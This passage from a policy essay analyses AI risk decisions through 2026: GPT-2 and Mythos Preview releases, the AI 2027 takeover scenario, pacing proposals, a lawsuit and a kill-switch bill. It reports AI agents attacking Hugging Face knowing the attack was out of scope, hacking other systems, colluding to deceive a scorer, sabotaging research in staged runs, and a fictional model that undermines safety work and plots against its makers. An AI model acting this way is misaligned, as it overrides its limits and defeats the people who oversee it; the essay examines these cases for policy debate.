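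The misuse that OpenAI imagined did eventually happen. In May 2024 the company reported that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that were using its models, by then much stronger than GPT-2, though none seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using them. OpenAI had worried about this misuse years early, and had probably overestimated its effect. Propagandists were never mainly short of fluent text, because they could hire people to write it cheaply.

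OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 but still trained its next model, GPT-3, which it described in 2020. The delay may also have made its later warnings less persuasive, because people are less likely to listen to a company that has already raised an alarm over a harmless model.

### Mythos Preview and measured ability

The next such alarm to get similar attention came from Anthropic, two of whose founders had worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because tests showed it was far better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before others had anything similar.

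A company that announces a dangerously capable model is also advertising it, so outside checks matter. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then turn it into a working break-in. Epoch AI found a real jump in turning flaws into break-ins, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

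Even with those doubts, Anthropic had a better case for restriction than OpenAI had in 2019. Few people can write a working attack, while many can write a fake news story, so a model that writes attacks adds more to what criminals can already do. Testers can also check whether an attack works, whereas the effect of a fake article depends on its readers. But the tests measured only the model's ability. The harm would also depend on who got access and how quickly defenders repaired their software, and Anthropic had to rely on judgment about both, as OpenAI had.

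A lead of seven months also limits what one company's restriction can achieve. If the trend held, other developers would reach the same level around November 2026 whatever Anthropic did. Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The head start was valuable only if defenders used it, and finding flaws faster is of limited use to defenders who cannot repair them at the same speed. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers.

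### Acting before the evidence is in

These decisions are examples of the "evidence dilemma", which Google DeepMind's safety plan also describes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, applies it to governments. AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so governments may impose useless or harmful rules if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait.

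In 1967, Ware warned that the ARPANET, a planned network of military contractors' computers, would be open to intruders. Its chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts, asked not to be required to add security. He compared it to requiring the Wright brothers' first aeroplane to fly fifty miles with twenty passengers, and thought the Russians would need decades to build anything like the network. Kaplan writes that Roberts was right about the decades, but in that time vast networks spread across the country with no provision for security. A strict rule in 1967 might have killed the project, but going so long without any rule left later governments with a problem that was far more expensive to fix.

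Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of proof biases policy. Companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems and can choose what to publish. Researchers also find it easier to study familiar, measurable harms, so a government that waits for proof will neglect the others. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, independent assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

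Their comparison with tobacco has a weakness. By the mid-1960s, large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the tobacco companies were disputing that evidence. There is no such body of evidence yet for loss of control of AI, so asking for more evidence is not necessarily a delaying tactic.

There is also a serious case for requiring evidence before regulating. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) calls on regulators to consider marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools such as search engines. By that measure, GPT-2 would have looked fairly harmless in 2019. Rules based on a guess can also target the wrong systems, burden small developers more than large ones, and stay in force after the guess proves wrong. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, objecting that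 it did not rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do.

NSDD-145 gives them some support, because good evidence of a danger did not lead to a good remedy. The directive gave the NSA, an intelligence agency, a role in securing private computers as well as the government's, which members of Congress saw as a threat to civil liberties. In 1987 Congress passed a law that left the NSA in charge of national-security systems and gave the rest to a civilian agency. Kaplan writes that the issue then largely disappeared from high-level politics, and that a dozen years after the directive, officials in the Clinton administration were shocked to discover how vulnerable the country was.

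The two camps partly agree, since Bommasani and colleagues also want more transparency and better monitoring of released systems. They differ mainly over what to do in the meantime, and the answer should depend on the downside of each measure. In the GPT-2 example, a delay with a downside of 2 that averted half of a harm of 100 was worthwhile if the harm was at least 4% likely. A measure with the same benefit but a downside of 20 would need a probability of 40%. An imagined danger can therefore justify an inquiry, a test or a staged release on weak evidence, while a general pause would need either much stronger evidence or a much larger harm to avert. People who fear extinction believe the harm is that large, and if they are right, even a small probability could justify a drastic measure. But nobody can estimate that probability from a story, and evidence from the disaster itself would come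 too late to prevent it.

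## The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a speculative scenario that describes, month by month, how an American company might build superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, by December 2027. Its dates, growth rates and footnotes make it harder to dismiss than a film about the future. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer it as their best guess about what might happen.

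The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Eli Lifland, a forecaster, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean had worked on AI policy, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. In an earlier forecast in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo correctly predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips, but he got many other things wrong.

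### The story and the models behind it

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses AI mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026, its AI systems help it improve its algorithms 50% faster. China steals one of its models in February 2027, and OpenBrain automates coding in March. By September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. With 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running, the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

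Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases. It develops the goals of continuing its research and gaining influence, and treats everything else as an annoying constraint. It sabotages the safety research that might expose it and plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own goals. An older model detects signs of this, worried staff write a memo, and in October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

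In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to Agent-4. The successor wins the trust of governments and kills humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee takes Agent-4 out of use and the company builds systems whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, though a small group holds most of the power. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed the most plausible to them, then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same start. They recommend neither as a plan, although they think slowing down is the better choice at the point where the endings split.

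The dates in AI 2027 come from two models. One extends a trend measured by METR, in which the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The other estimates how long human researchers would need for each later stage, then shortens the estimate to allow for help from AI. A stage that would take people ten years takes one year if AI makes research ten times as fast. The scenario also draws on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out the decisions of companies and governments.

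They were less sure of the dates than the story suggests. They thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI to arrive, but their medians, the dates by which they gave it a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that could outdo the best human coders was 2030.

AI 2027 attracted attention within days, and Yoshua Bengio recommended it as a way to notice important questions. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

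### How the forecasts have held up

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that progress on the measurable forecasts was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Forecast for 2025 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
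| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's head start over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

In AI 2027, the rapid takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and reaches superintelligence after 32. At 65% of that pace, those points would come after about 32 and 49 months, so the takeoff would run from the end of 2027 to the spring of 2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their range is mid-2028 to mid-2030. In the same post, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was the early 2030s.

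The 65% figure also depends on how the authors averaged their results. Seven of their 15 measurable predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged by category to stop these from dominating. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%. Choosing the lower figure counts in the authors' favour, but they were still assessing their own predictions. Other forecasters also overestimated progress. Respondents to a survey by AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded, expected a score of 88% on the same coding test by the end of 2025, but the best result was 81%.

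Critics found more serious faults in the timeline model. In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected to a version in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, after which AI could complete a task of any length. This assumption produces an early breakthrough almost regardless of AI's starting ability. The forecasters also admitted that they had drawn a widely shared graph incorrectly. Coding ability in 2025 was on schedule against the corrected curve, at 1.04 times the predicted pace, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the original curve. In July 2025 they pushed their median forecast back by a year and a half.

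AI 2027's original model implies that by the end of 2026 AI should complete, with 80% reliability, coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. By late 2026 this checkpoint, one of the scenario's main ones, had become hard to measure because of cheating, which had already undermined METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol.

AI 2027's forecasts about companies have a mixed record. AI 2027 predicted a single leader, but the actual race was much closer. The size of the lead matters for the scenario's central decision, because a company could stop and investigate with a nine-month lead but would fall behind with a lead of a few weeks. AI 2027 also predicted that the leader would keep a dangerous model from the public in January 2027. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview nine months earlier, but released a model of the same class two months after restricting it.

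Some of AI 2027's early forecasts about misalignment were easy. It predicted that training would give models basic "drives" and teach them a written set of rules, which the authors concede was already true when they published. It also predicted that models would flatter researchers and, in rigged demonstrations, lie to get better ratings, but that 2025 would bring no unprovoked incident as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. The authors now count the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, as a possible counterexample. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 resembled the story's Agent-3, which tries to make its results look good, more than Agent-4, which plots against the company. In the story, Agent-4 does not appear until September 2027, so the most important misalignment forecast, that a model will plot against its maker, is still untested. A correct forecast of OpenAI's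 revenue is no evidence for it, because that revenue would have been about as likely whether or not later models turn on their makers.

### The arithmetic of detail

Every detail added to a story makes the whole less likely. Suppose the race ending requires five steps: companies automate AI research, the resulting models are misaligned, monitoring does not prove it, managers carry on, and the models become able to take over. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of all five is:

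0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A reader who finds each step convincing may feel nearly sure of the ending, although it is only about 33% likely. With ten such steps, the likelihood would be 11%.

Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. He said that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but that working through specific events is valuable even when the particular sequence is unlikely.

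A scenario can also stand for a family of routes to the same outcome. A misaligned AI researcher could appear without any theft by China, at a different company or in a different year. If there are three independent routes and each is 10% likely, the chance that at least one of them happens is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.27

This reply is weaker if the routes depend on the same thing. Suppose all three require companies to automate AI research, which is 12.5% likely, and each route is 80% likely if that happens. Each is still 10% likely overall, but the chance of at least one is only about 12%, because usually either all three happen or none does. Most variations on *AI 2027* share that requirement, so people who disagree about the story should spend more time debating whether AI can automate research than what China will steal.

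A policy may also be worthwhile if only part of the scenario comes true. For example, better protection against theft would be useful if China is trying to steal AI models, even if no model ever acts against its developers.

### The dispute over speculation

Philosophers debated this kind of reasoning long before *AI 2027*, mostly in connection with nanotechnology. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised the habit of starting from a technology that might be possible and concluding that its consequences demand attention now. For example, the claim that people would face a hard moral question if science could defeat ageing becomes the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder. Nordmann objected that ethical concern is scarce and remote possibilities use it up. He contrasted this with global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real,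 without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it.

In *AI 2027*, an AI that does a company's research secretly designs a successor loyal to itself. *AI 2027* describes this in the present tense and puts its caveats in boxes and footnotes, so readers can easily move from asking whether it could happen to asking how to contain it. But Nordmann accepts extrapolations that underlie research people are already funding. AI companies are paying to automate AI research, so that part of the scenario meets his standard. Nobody is trying to build a disloyal successor, so he would ask what in today's training could produce one. Reward hacking is a partial answer.

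One of his examples shows the risk of dismissing too much. He mocked Nick Bostrom's 2006 argument that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years. By 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were predicting AGI within five years. They may be wrong, and they have products to sell, but the subject deserved some thought in 2007.

Other ethicists have replied to Nordmann that likelihood alone cannot decide how much attention a possibility deserves. If one outcome is 1% likely and another is 50% likely, but the first would be a thousand times worse, its expected harm is 20 times as great. A society that discussed only existing technologies would also have no ethical guidance for choosing what to develop. By this reasoning, a small chance that companies lose control of their own research could justify work on the problem now. But someone can always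 imagine a disaster large enough to outweigh its improbability.

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, offers a way to sort such arguments. He accepts that a mere possibility is sometimes reason enough for a warning. If a visitor to an arms factory puts a new pistol to his head for fun, someone should warn him that it might be loaded, even if there is no reason to think it is. But people can construct a similar warning against almost any action, since it could start a quarrel that ends in war. Hansson therefore proposes two tests. The test of alternative effects is whether an opposite effect is at least as plausible and as important. The test of alternative causes is whether the feared outcome is just as plausible without the action.

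Automated research could also reduce the risk by finding a disloyal model before it does harm. In *AI 2027*, an older AI catches Agent-4. This possibility weakens the argument against automating research, but defeats it only if detection is at least as plausible as concealment, and the older model in the story was falling behind Agent-4. Alternative causes weaken the argument less. Human researchers could build a misaligned model by accident, but a model can secretly shape its successor only if it does much of the research.

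Gregor Betz, a philosopher who has studied climate and energy scenarios, would divide the possibilities further. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz (2016) calls a possibility verified if someone has shown that it is consistent with what is known, falsified if someone has shown that it is not, and merely articulated if someone has described it but nobody has shown either. The claims around the same link fall into all three groups.

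| Claim | Status in late 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents work together to deceive a scorer | Verified | OpenAI's agents tried to in July 2026 |
| A model secretly interferes with AI research | Verified, in a simulation | Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 staged runs |
| A model designs a successor loyal to itself | Merely articulated | No known case, and no proof that it cannot happen |
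| One company was 3–9 months ahead in late 2025 | Falsified | The lead was 0–2 months |

A scenario still counts even if it has only been described and not shown to be possible. In *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning*, Betz (2016) recalls that the UN's climate panel understated the uncertainty about sea-level rise in 2001 because it based its range on models that did not represent the melting of polar ice sheets. The opposite mistake is to choose one scenario and ignore the rest. In 2015, auditors told the German government that dismantling the country's nuclear plants would cost between €29.9 billion and €77.4 billion, and a minister announced that the energy companies' reserves of €38.3 billion were enough.

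Sorting possibilities does not show how likely they are, and a government weighing an expensive measure will need at least a rough estimate of probability. *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models* (Dethier, 2023) criticises the case for replacing probabilities with possibilities in climate science.

### When a scenario may guide policy

These arguments suggest conditions for using a scenario in policy. The scenario should include a mechanism that starts from present circumstances, because otherwise nobody can apply Nordmann's question or Hansson's test of alternative causes. It should also specify checkpoints that others can observe before the disaster, so that a wrong scenario loses influence in time.

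Policymakers should treat rival scenarios alike. If they take seriously the possibility that AI deceives its makers, they must give equal consideration to the possibility that AI helps to catch deception, or that a pause backfires. *AI 2027* only partly meets this standard. It has two endings, and its authors offered prizes for competing scenarios, but both endings follow the same rapid takeoff. Betz calls it a fallacy to compare policies against a single baseline when that baseline is uncertain.

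Finally, the measure should impose little burden or be reversible if the scenario proves wrong. Hansson's warning about the pistol is persuasive partly because nothing is lost by putting the pistol down. In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, Hansson (2011) also recommends looking for a course of action that people could still defend afterward. A burdensome and permanent measure is hard to defend if the danger never appears.

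### Testing the authors' plan for an international slowdown

The authors have since moved from forecasting to advocacy. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) responded to Amodei's essay on pacing and called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and the two countries would then try to agree on an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States looked for ways to slow China down.

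As AI takes over AI research, models become dangerous faster than people learn to make them safe. Lifland thinks closing this gap will take many years, and the American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the United States probably can't close the gap alone. The time estimate is the argument's weak point. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from a reliable way to make models safe, even with AI's help, but other experts could reasonably disagree.

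Checkpoints are a bigger problem. Lifland wants to hold back the most dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely. Progress towards AI that automates research can be measured at least partly, but there is no agreed test for that level of confidence. Without one, each government could suspect the other of ending the slowdown early or prolonging it for advantage.

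The main rival scenario is the one Vance raised, in which America pauses and China does not. Like the argument about Agent-4, it rests on what could happen and should face the same tests. A pause might hand China the lead or bring it to the negotiating table, and nobody has shown which is more plausible. China could also acquire powerful AI without a pause, as it does in *AI 2027* by stealing a model while the Americans race ahead. Lifland allows for the rival scenario with a fallback in which American companies would start again if talks failed.

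The plan's greatest weakness is the harm it would cause. Companies can restart their research after a few months, but they may not recover a lost lead, and people who would have benefited from the research have to wait. A slowdown lasting many years would do far more harm, and the lost time could not be recovered if the danger turned out to be small.

Lifland also supports several less burdensome measures. One is a waiting period during which a company may not use a new model to help build more capable ones. His group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These figures are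 medians with wide uncertainty, and the group's earlier forecasting model needed correcting, so they are better for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

The waiting periods would be easy to reverse, but they would provide much less time than Lifland thinks is necessary. Outside testing, public reports of serious incidents and independent evaluators inside the companies, all of which he supports, come closest to meeting the four conditions. They would do little harm if *AI 2027* is wrong, and they would add some of the missing checkpoints on misalignment. The scenario is enough to justify these measures, but an open-ended pause would also need evidence from real systems. A pause with a fixed end date, tied to the opening of talks, would be easier to defend because companies could resume on a known day if China refused to negotiate.

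## The calls to slow down in 2026 and the lawsuit to stop new models

Much of the pressure to slow AI development in 2026 came from people who build AI. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed it by the next day, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

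The frontier lab employees behind the open letter wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Clark. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

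Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why companies wanted help slowing down. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each gains by racing while the others slow and falls behind if it slows alone. Sam Altman said that the July attack had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and that the industry might have to pace development while society prepared for new capabilities.

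Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders confirm that they have done so. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, responded favourably. Reuters described the executives' calls as calls for a pause, but Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training.

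He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access its employees have, so they could check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support because some coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

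Only the first step binds anyone, and it binds only Anthropic, which committed to it voluntarily. The company had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). This second essay outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and pacing more generally. Anthropic also promised to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei's proposed law would set that second wait at 60 to 90 days.

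| Measure | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Anthropic, by its own promise | Under way |
| 14-day wait and six-week training delay | Anthropic, by its own promise | Announced on 30 November |
| Limits shared by companies in democracies | Nobody | Proposed |
| Agreement with China on pace | Nobody | A hotline for reporting incidents, but no limits |
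| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers, if it passes | In committee in late November |
| Halt on more capable models | Five AI developers, if a court orders it | Lawsuit filed on 12 November |

The White House has also issued an accord that recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

### Experiments on bacteria

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong, and believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk.

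Recent experience partly supports this claim about when failures become informative. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left transcripts in which they recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway. A chatbot from 2023 could hardly have produced such a record. Anthropic's work on blackmail, which led to better training methods within months, also needed a model that could plan and carry out blackmail.

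But researchers had already found lasting problems in simpler systems. In 2016, an OpenAI system far cruder than any chatbot played a boat-racing game by circling to collect points instead of finishing the race. That fault, pursuing points over the intended goal, still interferes with tests ten years later. Anthropic researchers reported in December 2022 that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them, more than two years before OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT too flattering. Researchers can learn some things about complex systems from simple ones, just as biologists learned a great deal about how genes work from bacteria, though nothing about psychology.

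Amodei also assumes that the extra time would have gone mainly into experiments on models. The 2023 letter proposed using it for safety protocols, independent auditors and new laws, which can all be studied without a very capable model. Outside evaluators could have started working inside AI companies in 2023 and had three years of practice by July 2026.

Someone could also use the same comparison in 2028 to dismiss everything learned in 2026, because later models will always be more informative than current ones. Amodei does have a threshold in mind, the point at which models can act as agents and deceive people. But models past that threshold may also recognise tests and hide what they are doing, so the time when they are both informative and easy to study could be short. If so, that is the best time to slow down.

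### The suit of 12 November

The nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. They want a court order that would stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and stop AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

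Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with harms that are recent and mostly small. Besides the July attack, the plaintiffs list agents that tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gained access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. The news reports they cite attribute the library and healthcare incidents to OpenAI's models and the other two to Anthropic's.

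California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. The plaintiffs argue that the companies broke this law because their models threaten public health and disrupt people's use of their own property, including computers (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). A private plaintiff must also have lost money or property, so the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a case a doctors' association brought against the insurer Aetna.

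The nonprofits' most ambitious claim is that AGI development and recursive self-improvement are themselves unlawful practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported a day after the filing that no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. The companies did not immediately reply to the Associated Press. According to the headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers have urged caution about suing to prevent a future AI disaster.

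Incidents such as getting past a paywall do not justify halting an industry, so the plaintiffs argue that the harm will grow, because today's frontier systems are "the least capable they will ever be" and the companies have no reliable way to control them. They cite the companies' own statements. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

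Most of the argument depends on the claim about control. If companies get better at controlling their models as fast as the models become more capable, the harm need not grow. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on OpenAI's permissions test is some evidence that they can, although new kinds of cheating keep appearing. Amodei's 25% estimate shows that he knew of the danger, which may matter in court. It adds little to the evidence for the danger, because he based it largely on the same arguments that everyone else has.

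The statement about insurance is more useful. If a disaster would bankrupt a company long before it had compensated the victims, the company has too little to fear from a lawsuit, so liability alone cannot deter it from taking the risk. Some rule has to apply in advance, such as a halt or a testing requirement.

A halt on new models is a poor remedy for the documented incidents, because the models that caused them would stay in use. A halt in July would also have kept OpenAI from replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with a model that did better on the permissions test. But the plaintiffs are right to include development as well as deployment, because the July attack came from inside a test. A narrower order could forbid companies to test models with reduced safeguards unless they have proper isolation and monitoring.

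California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the same attack and under the same statute, but the suit does not require the court to accept a forecast. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "science fiction fantasies" about rogue AI. It argues from haste, saying the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. If the state proves this, the natural remedy is safer testing, which might slow OpenAI but would not stop it.

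### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a narrower remedy in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems or cut off users. The bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

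Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident, and the department could then order a response, up to a full shutdown. The order would stand while the company appealed, and the company could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying it. Serious incidents include a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

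None of this, however, applies to incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents were inside another company's systems, but the bill does not settle the point. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack. But the bill text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, which may explain why the bill fits the attack so poorly.

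The government also can't order a shutdown until someone notices an incident, and OpenAI discovered its agents' role a week after the attack had ended. The bill would be more useful against a model in public use that keeps causing damage while its maker hesitates to withdraw it. Lieu's office says that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut down two of Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities, so a clear legal power would fill a gap.

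The bill would not slow training, and Moran says that AI should keep advancing. The Alliance for Secure AI supports the bill while also suing for a halt. These positions are compatible because the off switch is for existing systems, while the halt would prevent new ones. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its current term ends. The FRONTIER Act, a rival bipartisan bill on oversight, has stalled partly over whether it should override state laws. Amodei, as quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants any federal law to let states go further in most areas and to leave companies liable for harm.

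### What a year's delay has to achieve

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units and delaying AGI by a year would cost 1. Then:

net gain from the delay = 100 × reduction in risk − 1

The delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by more than one percentage point, so the size of the risk alone does not determine whether to delay. If the risk is 40% and nobody learns anything during the year, the delay loses 1 unit. If the risk is 5% and a year's work halves it, the delay gains 1.5 units.

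Incidents still matter because they can raise the estimated risk, and the higher the risk, the smaller the share of it a delay has to remove to be worthwhile. At a risk of 10%, a year's delay has to remove more than a tenth of the risk. If the Hugging Face attack and the later improvement in OpenAI's models together raise the estimate to 14%, removing about a fourteenth is enough. The incident therefore makes a delay easier to justify, but it is not evidence that safety researchers can reduce the risk by even that much.

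The best length for a delay depends on the same thing. The table starts from a 14% risk and assumes that each year of delay removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. Delaying is worth continuing as long as another year would remove more than one percentage point from the risk.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Reduction in the first year | Best delay | Risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
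| 2% | 0.3 points | None | 14% |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 4 years | 9.2% |
| 20% | 2.8 points | 5 years | 4.6% |
| 50% | 7 points | 3 years | 1.8% |
| 90% | 12.6 points | 2 years | 0.1% |

Long delays make sense when safety research is moderately effective. If it is nearly useless, waiting achieves nothing, and if it is very effective, the work is soon done. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies that safety research could achieve almost nothing in 2023 but can achieve a lot today. Nobody has measured how effective it is. Past progress is an uncertain guide to what researchers would achieve during a slowdown, because safety methods have improved since 2023 while companies were racing, and some of that improvement depended on having newer models to study.

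The figure of 1 unit for a year's delay also needs a defence, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued for very different answers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only people who are alive now. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will eventually die of something that such a system might cure. A person with 40 years left, who could expect 1,400 if AI ended ageing and disease, would gain on average even if the risk of catastrophe were as high as 97%:

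1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.97

That calculation compares going ahead now with never doing so, whereas pacing only postpones the benefits. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. Even if AGI would have saved all of them, a year's delay would lead to 0.75% as many deaths as human extinction. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, which is close to the threshold in the invented example. If AGI would have saved only a tenth of them, the threshold falls to 0.075 points.

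Under many of his assumptions, Bostrom finds it best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He and Amodei agree that delay is most valuable late, when researchers can work on something close to the dangerous system. The July attack is a problem for this advice because the agents escaped while the prototype was still far from release. A pause would have to begin before such tests, or the tests would need much better containment.

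In his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003), however, Bostrom argued that if all the people who might live in the distant future count equally, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. On that view, almost any delay that reduces the risk is worthwhile. People who agree on every fact about the July attack can therefore still disagree about how fast to develop AI, because they give different weight to people who do not exist yet.

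### Objections from both sides

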